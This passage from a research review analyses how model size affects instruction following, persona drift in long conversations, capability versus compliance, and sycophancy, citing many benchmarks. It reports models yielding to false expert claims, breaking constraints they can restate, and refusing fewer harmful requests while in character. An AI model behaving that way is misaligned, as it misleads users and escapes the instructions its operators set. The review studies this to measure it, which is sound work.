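Within Qwen3.5, the 27-billion-parameter model's lead over the 4-billion-parameter model likewise falls from 10.5 points to 4.2, but it stays steady when measured in logits, at 0.57 and 0.52. ComplexIF has only 215 tasks with three constraints, and the lead on those tasks is 1.5 times its random error.

Individual constraints do not get harder when a task has more of them. On average, models met between 33% and 40% of constraints whether a task had one, two or three. Pass rates decline because a model must meet every constraint to pass. As on IFEval++, failures tend to fall on the same tasks, so pass rates are higher than they would be if failures were independent, by 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. The filter may also make the decline smaller, because it removed combinations of three constraints that the strong model failed in all eight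 attempts, and the remaining combinations are probably easier than random ones.

A second set of 1,471 ComplexIF tasks covers instructions beyond format, such as keeping a tone, a role or a scope. Over a third of these tasks have a system prompt. In one, the prompt tells the model to act as Pixel, a playful social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023. When asked about trends in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone but presented its advice as the current state of the platform. Language models grade these tasks, and the choice of grader changes the apparent effect of size. When grading the same replies, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored Qwen3.5 27B 12 points above the 4-billion-parameter version, but GPT-OSS 120B scored it only 8 points above. GPT-OSS 120B tends to mark weak models up and strong ones down.

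### Whether long conversations make models worse

Xu and colleagues found no sign that longer conversations were harder. Between the fourth and tenth user messages, the average pass rate rose by 0.53 percentage points with each extra message (standard error 0.46), which is compatible with no effect or with a fall of only about 2 points over the whole range. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those from just before the final reply. Xu and colleagues conclude that models keep track of the constraints but have difficulty satisfying several together.

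Three other studies do report a decline. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations with constraints taken from real user chats, and scored every turn. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, accuracy fell as conversations got longer, and it fell most when new constraints kept being added.

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) made the length of each conversation depend on how well the model did. In their benchmark, EvolIF, a program decides at each turn whether the user continues a topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and which constraints to add, drop or alter. A language model turns this into a message in the style of a particular user, and the tested model writes its own replies. The simulated user starts with three units of patience, loses one after each failed turn and regains all three after a successful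 one, so the conversation ends after three failures in a row. In 150 conversations, GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and followed every instruction in 14.1 of them. Mistral Large 3, the lowest-scoring of the ten models, lasted 7.9 turns and succeeded in 3.9. Performance dropped most steeply around turns 4 and 11.

Failures on EvolIF came in clusters. GPT-5 succeeded on 73% of turns overall, but Jia and colleagues report only 29% success on turns right after a failure. The 29% is probably too low, because a conversation that collapsed after a few turns counts as much as one that lasted thirty. The totals allow a rough correction. If every conversation ended with three failures in a row, GPT-5 had about 4.2 chances to recover per conversation and recovered at most 2.2 times, or 53%, which is still well below 73%.

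In terms of the earlier calculation, $b$ seems to be much lower than $a$. Earlier mistakes may cause later ones. Another possible explanation is that a constraint often stays in force from one turn to the next, so a model that cannot follow it will fail repeatedly whatever its history contains. One could separate the two explanations by replacing a failed reply with a correct one and checking whether the next reply improves.

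EvolIF provides little evidence about the effect of model size because its ten models come from ten developers and differ in much besides size. The patience rule also magnifies the differences between models. GPT-5's success rate per turn was about 1.5 times that of Mistral Large 3, but GPT-5 lasted 2.5 times as long.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete tasks, such as a programming exercise, into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Across six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received everything in one message. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied too heavily on that answer. Small and large models lost similar proportions of their scores.

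These results are all compatible with the flat line in ComplexIF. The shortest ComplexIF conversations have four user messages, so any loss between the first message and the fourth, which is part of the range that Laban and colleagues tested, would not show. The longest have ten messages, while SEQUOR goes up to fifty. ComplexIF also varies the number of constraints separately from conversation length, whereas constraints can accumulate as an EvolIF conversation goes on.

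The fixed history probably matters too. In the poem task, all three earlier poems obeyed the rules in force at the time, so the tested model had three worked examples in addition to the rules. A small model that would have lost track of the rules by the fifth message never gets the chance to do so. The filter could also hide an effect of length. If long conversations were harder, the strong model would have failed all eight attempts on more of them, and the ones left in the test would be the easier ones. Xu and colleagues do have good evidence that models can apply a constraint from several messages back when the conversation so far has gone well. Even in those conversations, a model can recall a constraint perfectly and still break it.

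### Drift without an assigned persona

Choi and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other about 36 personal themes. The themes come from a 1997 psychology experiment on how strangers become close, and include a most treasured memory, the relationship with one's mother and what one would regret never having told someone. The system prompt in the main experiment assigned no persona and only included an instruction for each copy to share its thoughts briefly with its partner. They ran 20 such conversations for each of nine models.

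After themes 12, 24 and 36, the model filled in fourteen psychological questionnaires with the conversation so far in its prompt. These produce 40 scores, on matters from extraversion to attitudes to money. Choi and colleagues counted a score as stable if their statistical tests found no significant change between the three points. The number of stable scores out of 40 was:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
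|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | – |
| Qwen2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | – |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI has not published, had 7 and 5. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more and that size matters more than family. The numbers fall with size in all three open families, but the drop in Qwen2 is small. In Llama 3.1, the whole drop happens between 8 and 70 billion parameters, with little change from 70 to 405 billion.

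A count of stable scores is also an awkward measure of drift because it depends on how consistent a model's answers are, as well as how far they moved. If the answers vary a lot from one conversation to the next, the noise can hide a real change, and the score counts as stable. If they vary very little, even a tiny shift is statistically significant. A smaller model could therefore look more stable simply because its answers are noisier.

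In the conversations, small models often gave no personal details. A typical reply described the model as a digital being without personal experiences or emotions. Large models produced invented biographies. One included a childhood beach holiday spent building sandcastles with siblings, and another included an embarrassing audition for a school play. Choi and colleagues grouped the replies by topic and looked at the most typical words in the ten main topics for each model size. Forms such as "I've" and "you're" appeared among these words 0 times for small models, 2 times for medium ones and 8 times for large ones.

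Choi and colleagues suggest that a large model treats the biographical details it invents as information about itself, so its questionnaire answers shift as those details accumulate. A model that keeps repeating that it is an AI has nothing new to take into account. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading the conversations. Nobody tested whether the scores stayed stable when the invented details were removed. Choi and colleagues also warn that the small models were explaining concepts as an AI more than taking part in the conversation, so their identity was stable only in an unusual sense.

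A second experiment did use personas, but only with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so it doesn't compare small and large models. Llama went from 7 stable scores without a persona to 16 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and 10 with emotionally sensitive ones. (These figures follow the results table; one passage in the text swaps them.) GPT-4o went from 5 without a persona to 2 with the outgoing type and 6 with the sensitive type. A persona may therefore have steadied the largest Llama model. However, each type of persona had only 10 conversations instead of 20, and tests with half the data miss more changes, which may account for some of the extra stability.

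### Loss of an assigned persona

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested whether a model keeps a role the developer gives it, which is closer to the tutor's situation. The system message assigned one of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The user's messages came from one of two fixed lists of 102. One list was an interview about the character's life and opinions, and the other was made up of requests from real chatbot users, such as one for a four-day itinerary for Lyon. The models wrote their own replies, so any slips stayed in the conversation.

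To follow the persona over time, the researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from beginning to end, and added a test question after each cut. This could be a question about the character, a general task, an IFBench prompt, or a harmful request that a model should refuse. The answers showed how the model would behave at that point without changing the dialogue itself. A language model graded most of the answers. Its agreement with a human grader was nearly perfect on refusals, moderate on questions about the character, and slight on general tasks.

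The models gradually lost their personas and responded more as they would without one. This happened much sooner with ordinary requests, where replies were significantly less faithful to the persona by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, fidelity was significantly worse only in the last rounds. Whether a moderately long test finds any drift can therefore depend on the conversation topic alone.

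Size reduced the loss without removing it, and even the largest models changed significantly between the first round and the last. Luz de Araujo and colleagues estimated the effect with regressions that predict the change over the dialogue from the size of the model. The coefficients are apparently in percentage points:

| Measure | Effect of one step up in size on the change from first to last round | 95% interval |
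|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of replies in the dialogue | +13.8 | 5.4 to 22.2 |
| Questions about the character | +17.9 | 12.9 to 23.0 |
| Error in the character's personality scores | −4.6 | −8.6 to −0.7 |
| General tasks | −4.2 | −7.7 to −0.7 |
| IFBench | +1.0 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | −8.8 | −13.6 to −3.9 |

Larger models do better in the first three rows. For example, if a small model's score on questions about its character fell by 30 points over the dialogue, the regression would predict a fall of about 12 points for a model one size larger.

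The coefficients for general tasks and refusals are negative because larger models lose less when they play a character, so they have less to regain. At the start, a model playing a character does worse on general tasks and refuses fewer harmful requests than the same model without one. It improves on both as the character fades. The initial gap is smaller in larger models, by 8.9 points per step on general tasks and 5.1 on refusals.

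Model size had no clear effect on how IFBench scores changed over the dialogue. In that test, the constraint is part of the latest message, so it measures whether a model can follow a new instruction after a long history, whereas keeping a persona requires following an old one. In the interviews, the persona faded while IFBench scores went up and down without a trend, so a long history seems to interfere more with following old instructions than new ones.

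### How few size comparisons there are

The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty of the result. The regression groups size into three levels: the smaller model of each family, the larger model of each family, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose parameter count Google has not published. It also assumes that each step up has the same effect. Only three comparisons are between models of known size: Gemma 3 at 4 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion, and Nemotron at 8 and 49 billion.

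Testing each model on eight characters narrows the intervals, but we can learn little from it about how a fourth pair of models would behave. If size had no effect, all three pairs would still differ in the same direction one time in four.

The Qwen3 pair is also ambiguous, because the larger model is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters, which makes it the smaller of the two by that count. The Nemotron models differ in training as well as size, because they derive from different versions of Llama.

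### How the two designs can produce opposite results

In the main experiment by Choi and colleagues, a model that answers every personal question with a reminder that it is an AI would look very stable, while one that readily invents a childhood would drift. If both were given the role of Lestat in the interview designed by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the first would get the lowest mark for staying in character if it kept mentioning that it is an AI, and the second could do well. Readiness to play a part therefore counts as drift when the model has no assigned role, but as fidelity when it has one. If this readiness grows with model size, both studies could be right.

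This explanation fits the later study less well, because the small models there readily played their characters at first. Gemma 3 4B, playing Michael Scott, treated a question about sniping a politician as one about exposing a politician. Declining to talk about themselves may therefore have been a habit of certain small models from 2024 more than a result of their size. If so, the explanation accounts for the drift that Choi and colleagues found, but not for the advantage of larger models in the later study. Larger models may be better at using a system prompt that appeared tens of thousands of tokens earlier.

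The conversation partner also differs. When two copies of a model talk, each can build on what the other makes up, and both can drift off course together. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that such set-ups mix the effect of a long conversation with the effect of two models influencing each other. A fixed list of questions avoids this problem but, unlike real users, doesn't react to what the assistant says.

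The range of sizes is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Choi and colleagues found the sharpest change between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and both Nemotron models fall within that range. For a developer who assigns a role and expects a model to keep it, the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues is more relevant. It found a moderate advantage for larger models, based on three pairs of models.

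## Being able to follow an instruction and being disposed to follow it

Most benchmarks record the same failure whether a model couldn't follow an instruction or could but didn't. A model that writes 62 words under a 50-word limit may be unable to count them. A tutoring model told to ask questions instead of giving answers can still ask them, even if it gives away the answer in its thirtieth reply. These two causes of failure may change with model size in different ways.

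### A pass rate as a product

If a model never passes a test item that is beyond its abilities, its pass rate is

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{able})$$

The first factor is capability, the share of items on which the model can produce the requested behaviour. The second is compliance, how often it does so when it can.

Suppose a small model can follow the instructions in half of a test's items, and follows those instructions 90% of the time. It passes $0.50 \times 0.90 = 45\%$ of the test. A large model that can follow the instructions in 95% of the items, but follows those only 60% of the time, passes $0.95 \times 0.60 = 57\%$. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that the large model follows instructions better, though it is much less likely to follow an instruction it is able to follow.

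On an easy test where both models can do every item, the small model would score 90% and the large one 60% at the same compliance rates. Two studies of these models could therefore report opposite effects of size without either making a measurement error.

Many IFBench constraints involve counting words or copying text exactly, so failures there often reflect a lack of capability. Staying on an assigned topic or avoiding a banned word takes little skill, so failures mostly reflect a lack of compliance. The same is often true of instructions about procedure. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes producing the requested outcome from following the requested steps, such as reading each file individually instead of using a batch tool on all of them. A model that uses the batch tool could usually have read the files one by one.

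Scoring task success and instruction-following separately can reveal differences between models that a single score hides. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) graded models on both. Task success scores were close to the maximum, but several models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, scored roughly 20 to 30 points below the strongest ones on following instructions. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested five models with up to 20 constraints at once and found that a model's compliance varied with the type, number and position of the constraints.

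### Compliance on questions that the model can answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, came close to measuring compliance on its own. They gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 the same questions under two instructions. The first was to give the correct answer. The second was to give an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's true sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Among the questions a model had answered correctly under the first instruction, they counted how often it gave the same correct answer under the second. They call this the instruction-following failure rate.

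| Qwen3.5 | Ordinary accuracy, reading test | Failure rate, reading test | Failure rate, film reviews | Failure rate, arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4B | 90.6% | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 92.8% | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27B | 95.0% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

On the reading test, capability rises from 70% to 95% between the smallest and largest models, while compliance rises from 4% to 96%. Multiplying the two gives about 3% for the smallest model and 91% for the largest, and nearly all of that difference comes from compliance. The larger model in this family is more compliant, unlike the larger model in the invented example.

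The trend is uneven. The 27-billion-parameter model did worse than the 9-billion one on MultiArith, and the 9-billion model did worse than the 4-billion one on film reviews. The smallest model's arithmetic figure is based on only about 16 problems it could solve. The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal in the middle of the size range. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings.

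The failure rate counts only returns to the usual answer, so a model can avoid failure without following the instruction. A model that picked one of four options at random would seem to comply 75% of the time, and in arithmetic any wrong number would pass as compliance. A model that knows the right answer may also be unable to give a wrong one on purpose. For multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina read the preferred letter from the model's first token, with reasoning switched off. The model therefore had to identify the correct option and avoid it in a single step, which some of the small models may have been unable to do.

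### Constraints that models can restate but still break

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models break constraints because they lose track of them. Each of the benchmark's 38 research briefs has five to eight hard constraints, such as resource limits, and three to five banned moves. In the pressure condition, a model wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns while the user asked it to make the idea more novel, strengthen the design or add another component. In a neutral condition, the user only said "Continue."

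After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate the objective, constraints and bans word for word. The main conversation never included these answers, so they could not act as reminders. The brief was still in the text, so the probe tested whether the model could find and reproduce the constraints more than whether it remembered them. At the last probe, every answer that was not cut off met the required 80% accuracy.

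Kruthof counted a run as "knowing but violating" if the restatement was accurate and a grader judged that the proposal stretched or broke at least one hard constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, the share of such runs for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under pressure was 42.1% at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. For GPT-5.4, the share never exceeded 21.1%. Each figure comes from 38 runs.

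Restating a budget limit is much easier than designing a study that stays within it, so the probe alone cannot show that the models were able to comply. The change over time is better evidence. Flash-Lite's share of non-compliant proposals rose by 45 points between the first proposal and the fifth, so at least 45% of its runs went from compliant to non-compliant. In those runs, the model had been able to satisfy the constraints on the same topic a few messages earlier. However, each added component makes a budget harder to keep. A model that adds one is following the user's latest request, so part of what looks like disobedience is a choice between two instructions.

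The measured violation rate depends heavily on the grader. Under pressure, the share of final proposals with a violation ranged across the seven models from 7.9% to 93.4% when Opus graded them and from 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 was also one of the tested models, and it had the lowest share under both graders. Most violations were mild, and Opus gave 91% of the proposals with violations the score just below perfect.

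Even the same grader can produce inconsistent violation rates. Opus judged 76.3% of Flash-Lite's final proposals to be in violation when it graded them overall, but when it checked constraints one by one, it found only 7.6% unsatisfied on average. No brief has more than eight constraints, so with that average, at most 61% of proposals could have broken one. The finding that violations increase under pressure is more reliable, since human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

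The study provides little evidence about parameter count because most of the models are product tiers of undisclosed size. GPT-5.4 had a lower share than GPT-5.4-mini (7.9% against 15.8%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower share than Flash-Lite (25.0% against 76.3%). The cheaper models are presumably smaller, but their developers may also have trained them differently. Of the two models with published sizes, Llama 3.3 70B had a higher share than Qwen3-235B (93.4% against 55.4%), but they come from different companies.

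### Tests that score obedience in opposite ways

In *Nevermind*, Kim (2024) inserted into a long text the false statement that Charles Darwin and Jane Austen were the main actors in the 1997 film *Titanic*. Kim told twelve models to treat the text as true and not to correct it, then asked them who starred in the film. Naming Darwin and Austen counted as success, and mentioning DiCaprio or Winslet lost marks. Medium-sized models often gave the requested names but then corrected them. In another test, the text recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and the prompt banned the word "sandwich". Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters still used it.

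Kim concludes that larger models are more obedient. The evidence for a trend is weak because each test used a single fact or word, the models came from many developers, and Kim reports the results mainly as coloured grids. But Kim clearly counts it as a success when a model sets aside what it knows on request.

Sycophancy tests, such as the one by De Marez and colleagues, count a very similar act as a failure. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) treats agreement with a mistaken belief in the prompt as susceptibility. Base models were generally at least as susceptible as their instruction-tuned versions, although the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed with the belief 18.1% more than its base model did. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gave models short false statements that contradicted their stored knowledge. In all three families tested, the instruction-tuned models adopted these statements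 less often than the base models did. The tuned models still accepted false facts that came in a credible passage.

Kim's prompt explicitly told the model to accept the false statement, and a good assistant should follow that instruction. It should resist a false claim that the prompt merely states, because the claim is only information that may or may not be reliable. This could explain why training models to follow instructions makes them follow the prompt less when it contains only a bare claim.

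Suppose a small model adopts a false statement 60% of the time when told to and 50% of the time when the statement merely appears in the prompt, while a large model does so 95% and 55% of the time. The large model would do better by 35 points on Kim's kind of test, but worse by 5 points on a sycophancy test. It is much better at telling an instruction from a claim, since its two rates differ by 40 points and the small model's by only 10, but seeing this requires both tests. Sycophancy scores are also harder to interpret because a model may resist either because it is confident in its answer or because pressure has little effect on it.

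### Instructions that conflict with a pattern

A conversation can also pull a model away from an instruction without anyone making a claim or a request. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told a model to answer every question in a certain way, then inserted between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant had apparently done something else. For instance, the instruction was to always answer "USA", but all the earlier answers were "EU". Some tests required a fixed phrase like this, and others required full replies, such as translations into Russian after a series of translations into French. They tested 13 models, including two pairs from the same family:

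| Share of replies that followed the instruction | Fixed phrase | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |

The larger model did worse in three of the four comparisons within a model family, but only Gemma 3's gap on fixed phrases clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty. Two 70-billion-parameter models differed in their results by almost the maximum possible. Camassa and Shiller conclude that size poorly predicts resistance to a pattern, and they suspect that post-training matters more.

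The fixed-phrase tests measure almost only compliance, because any of these models can write "USA". Claude Opus 4.6 could write every phrase, but it followed the instruction 87% of the time when the phrase was true or fitted its training, such as "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful", and 6% when the phrase was false or went against its training. Letting a model reason first also raised compliance without changing its parameters. Hermes-4 went from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases, and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 64%.

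Following the pattern counts as a failure in this study, but people often rely on the same behaviour. Someone who puts three worked examples in a prompt wants the model to continue in the same way. A model that ignored all patterns would do very well in the study but be harder to steer with examples.

### Reaching the target without side effects

Pass-or-fail scoring also ignores everything the instruction didn't mention. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, therefore measure steerability as a distance. They asked models to rewrite texts and scored four attributes with fixed formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each attribute is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in a four-dimensional "goal-space". If the original text is at $z_0$, the target at $z^*$ and the rewritten text at $\hat{z}$,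 the steering error is

$$\lVert \hat{z} - z^* \rVert$$

Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite overshoots or undershoots the target, measured along the line from the original to the target and divided by the length of the requested change. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the rewrite's sideways distance from that line, divided by the total distance the text moved.

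Suppose we measure only reading difficulty and formality. A text starts at (0.3, 0.3), and the user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.7, 0.3). The model's version lands at (0.6, 0.6). Its reading difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. Its formality also rose by 0.3, and the total movement is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$, so orthogonality is about 0.71. This would count as fairly successful on a test that measured only reading difficulty, even though formality rose as much as difficulty did.

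Chang and colleagues tested 64 source texts with 32 goals each. In Llama 3.1, median miscalibration, the error in how far a text moved toward its goal, fell from 0.667 at 8 billion parameters to 0.455 at 70 billion. Orthogonality, which measures unintended movement, stayed high across the Llama 3 models. Even the lowest median, 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B, means slightly more unintended than intended movement. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, and overall steering error barely improved with size. A researcher who measured only progress toward the target would therefore conclude that larger models are easier to steer, while one who measured side effects could report almost no trend.

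Both parts are necessary because a model can avoid side effects by doing nothing. In a simpler, two-attribute version of the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B returned the original text unchanged for 13% of prompts.

### Whether capability and compliance can be separated

The product formula assumes a clear line between what a model can and cannot do. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might satisfy a request once in a hundred attempts. It would probably look unable if tested once. With 128 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%$, so it would probably look able but rarely compliant. The number of attempts therefore determines whether the same low pass rate is attributed to ability or to disposition. A comparison across sizes should at least use the same number of attempts for every model.

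A small number of repeated attempts is still informative. Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each text several times and kept the version closest to the target. With four attempts, its median steering error was 0.404, compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1 with one attempt. The small model could therefore often produce a better rewrite than it usually did. Additional training on the two-attribute task cut its average error from 0.300 to 0.119, below the 0.210 reached by keeping the best of 128 attempts. Training is a less conclusive test because it may have taught the model something new as well as changing which existing abilities it used.

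Another way to test capability is to strengthen the instruction and see which failures disappear. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play poker while writing down its estimated chance of winning, the odds, a rule for combining them and its decision. The model contradicted the rule it had just written in 13.9% of decisions. In an earlier run, 99.5% of these errors were on the cautious side, whereas a model that couldn't compare the numbers would have erred in both directions. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the rate fell to 6.8%. Disposition therefore caused about half of these failures, and the cause of the rest is uncertain.

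An instruction can also reduce what a model is able to do. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that the two activities interfere with each other and that performance suffers. A model may be able to solve a problem when asked plainly, but not while obeying a formatting rule. Testing it without the rule would then overstate its capability under the rule and make it look less compliant than it is. One partial remedy is to stop requiring correct answers. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) counts an instruction as followed if the answer is of the requested type, even if it is wrong. A model asked for the capital of Australia would therefore comply by answering Sydney, but not by writing a poem about Australia.

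Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, avoid the problem by choosing goals that the model has already achieved. They split the shortfall from the best imaginable result into two gaps:

$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_{S})}_{\text{producibility}} + \underbrace{(r^*_{S} - r(h))}_{\text{steerability}}$$

Here $r^*_X$ is the value to the user of the best possible output, $r^*_S$ is the value of the best output the model can produce, and $r(h)$ is the value of the output the user actually gets. To remove the producibility gap, the researchers asked people to write prompts that would make a model reproduce an image or headline it had already generated. In the headline test, people could not use words from the target in their prompts unless the original headline also contained them.

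Human judges were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts to reproduce an image, and very satisfied with only 17% of the headlines written by five language models. Among image models of the same family, larger ones did only slightly better. Some of the difficulty probably lies in describing a picture or a tone of voice, which depends on the user as well as the model. The measure is also easy to game when used alone, because a model that always produced the same output would count as perfectly steerable.

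## How size affects resistance to social pressure in 56 models

Most studies of sycophancy record only whether a model's answer changed, so they can't separate the model's confidence in the right answer from its sensitivity to pressure. De Marez and colleagues measured both in 56 open models, and their results explain part of the disagreement about size.

### Earlier findings on size

Early evidence suggested that larger models were more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Their graph showed this increase even in base models, though a later post, *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, disputes this for OpenAI's base models. At least some of these tests involved questions of opinion, such as whether most research on text generation is on the wrong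 track.

Larger models often resist social pressure better when the question has a definite answer. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once neutrally and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. In both model families they tested at three sizes, larger models adopted the false answer less often. Ranaldi and Pucci (2023), in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, found that smaller models more often followed wrong hints on questions with a definite answer, while larger models agreed more with users' opinions.

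Two other studies contradict this even for questions with a definite answer. Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, had one Llama 2 chat model argue for each possible answer in turn and recorded how often another chose that answer. The largest model was the easiest to influence. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, had the user suggest a wrong answer after a model had answered a science question correctly. They report no clear correlation with size.

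| Share of suggestions the model adopted | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Celebi and colleagues | 94% (1.5B) | 69% (7B) | 36% (14B) |
| Gemma 3, Celebi and colleagues | 79% (4B) | 52% (12B) | 40% (27B) |
| Gemma 3, Zhang and colleagues | 93% (4B) | 68% (12B) | 51% (27B) |
| Qwen2.5, Zhang and colleagues | 98% (7B) | 15% (32B) | 62% (72B) |
| Llama 2 chat, Anagnostidis and Bulian | 67% (7B) | 69% (13B) | 92% (70B) |

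These percentages measure slightly different things, because those from Celebi and colleagues include questions that the model got wrong even without pressure. On questions they first answered correctly, the Qwen2.5 models switched to the false answer 92%, 59% and 24% of the time, from smallest to largest, and the Gemma 3 models 70%, 38% and 29%. Knowing less therefore does not fully explain why the smaller models gave in more often.

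The Llama 2 percentages include correct suggestions, which a model should adopt. But every question has at least two options, so at most half of the suggestions were correct. Even if the 70-billion-parameter model adopted all the correct ones, it must also have adopted at least 84% of the false ones. The 7-billion-parameter model adopted only 67% of all suggestions, and presumably no more than that of the false ones, so the larger model was easier to mislead.

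The reversal that Zhang and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 depended on how the user applied pressure. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were both about 95% accurate. When the false claim was part of the original question, they rejected it 92% and 88% of the time, respectively. The large gap in the table appeared only when the user objected after the model had answered. A second, harder set of questions could not have shown much of a trend, because every Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 model gave up at least 94% of its correct answers.

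### Truth margin and sensitivity

De Marez and colleagues start from the probabilities that a model assigns to a true and a false answer under a neutral prompt. The truth margin is the difference between their logarithms:

$$S_0 = \ln P(\text{true}) - \ln P(\text{false})$$

With two options, this is the log odds of the true answer, so the unit is the logit. A margin of zero means that the model has no preference, and a margin of 2 means that it gives the true answer 88% of the probability. The experimenters then add social pressure to the prompt and calculate the margin again. If $S_t$ is the new margin, the shift is

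$$\Delta S = S_t - S_0$$

A negative shift means the model moved toward the false answer. An answer flips when pressure pushes a positive margin below zero, that is, when $-\Delta S > S_0$. De Marez and colleagues use "manipulation sensitivity" to mean how far a given kind of pressure shifts the margin.

A large model can shift further than a small one under social pressure and still keep its answer, if it starts with a larger margin. Suppose we ask two models whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, and the user mentions an expert who says Sydney. The small model initially favors Canberra by 2 logits and shifts by 3 toward Sydney. It ends at −1, with 27% of the probability on Canberra, so its answer flips. The large model starts at 8 and shifts by 5. It ends at 3, with 95% on Canberra, so its answer doesn't change.

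After the pressure, the large model is 4 logits ahead. It gained 6 from its larger margin and lost 2 by being more sensitive:

$$\underbrace{3-(-1)}_{\text{lead under pressure}} = \underbrace{(8-2)}_{\text{truth margin}} + \underbrace{(-5-(-3))}_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

De Marez and colleagues apply this subtraction to pairs of real models on the same items.

Anagnostidis and Bulian earlier found that models resisted false suggestions better on datasets where they were more accurate, as we would expect if accurate models have larger margins. Margins are less likely to explain the Qwen2.5 reversal, because the two models were equally accurate but the larger one gave in four times as often. The larger model was probably more sensitive to that form of objection.

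The form of the pressure can matter a lot. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 70B adopted a randomly chosen wrong number 98% of the time when the prompt only recommended it, but 16% of the time when the prompt also included an argument for it. The arguments often contained bad reasoning, which the model apparently detected.

### How the experiment worked

De Marez and colleagues used models from OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters. They matched 23 base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size. The questions came from PlausibleQA, a dataset that lists plausible wrong answers, and each item offered the true answer and one of five false ones. They ran every item with the options in both orders and averaged the margins, because models often favour an option because of its position.

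They also tried to exclude questions that a model couldn't answer. They put pressure on a model only if it favoured the true answer under the neutral prompt and had answered the question correctly in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. Although one correct attempt was enough, the median retained item had 19, so a flip usually meant that the model had abandoned an answer it could produce reliably.

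Of the 13 manipulations, eight endorsed the false answer. Averaged over all 56 models, they produced the following flip rates:

| Who endorsed the false answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert | 55% |
| A user who is very sure | 47% |
| A random person | 46% |
| A user, at two middle levels of certainty | 34% and 24% |
| Someone offering a reward for it | 33% |
| A majority of people | 21% |
| A user who is very unsure | 17% |

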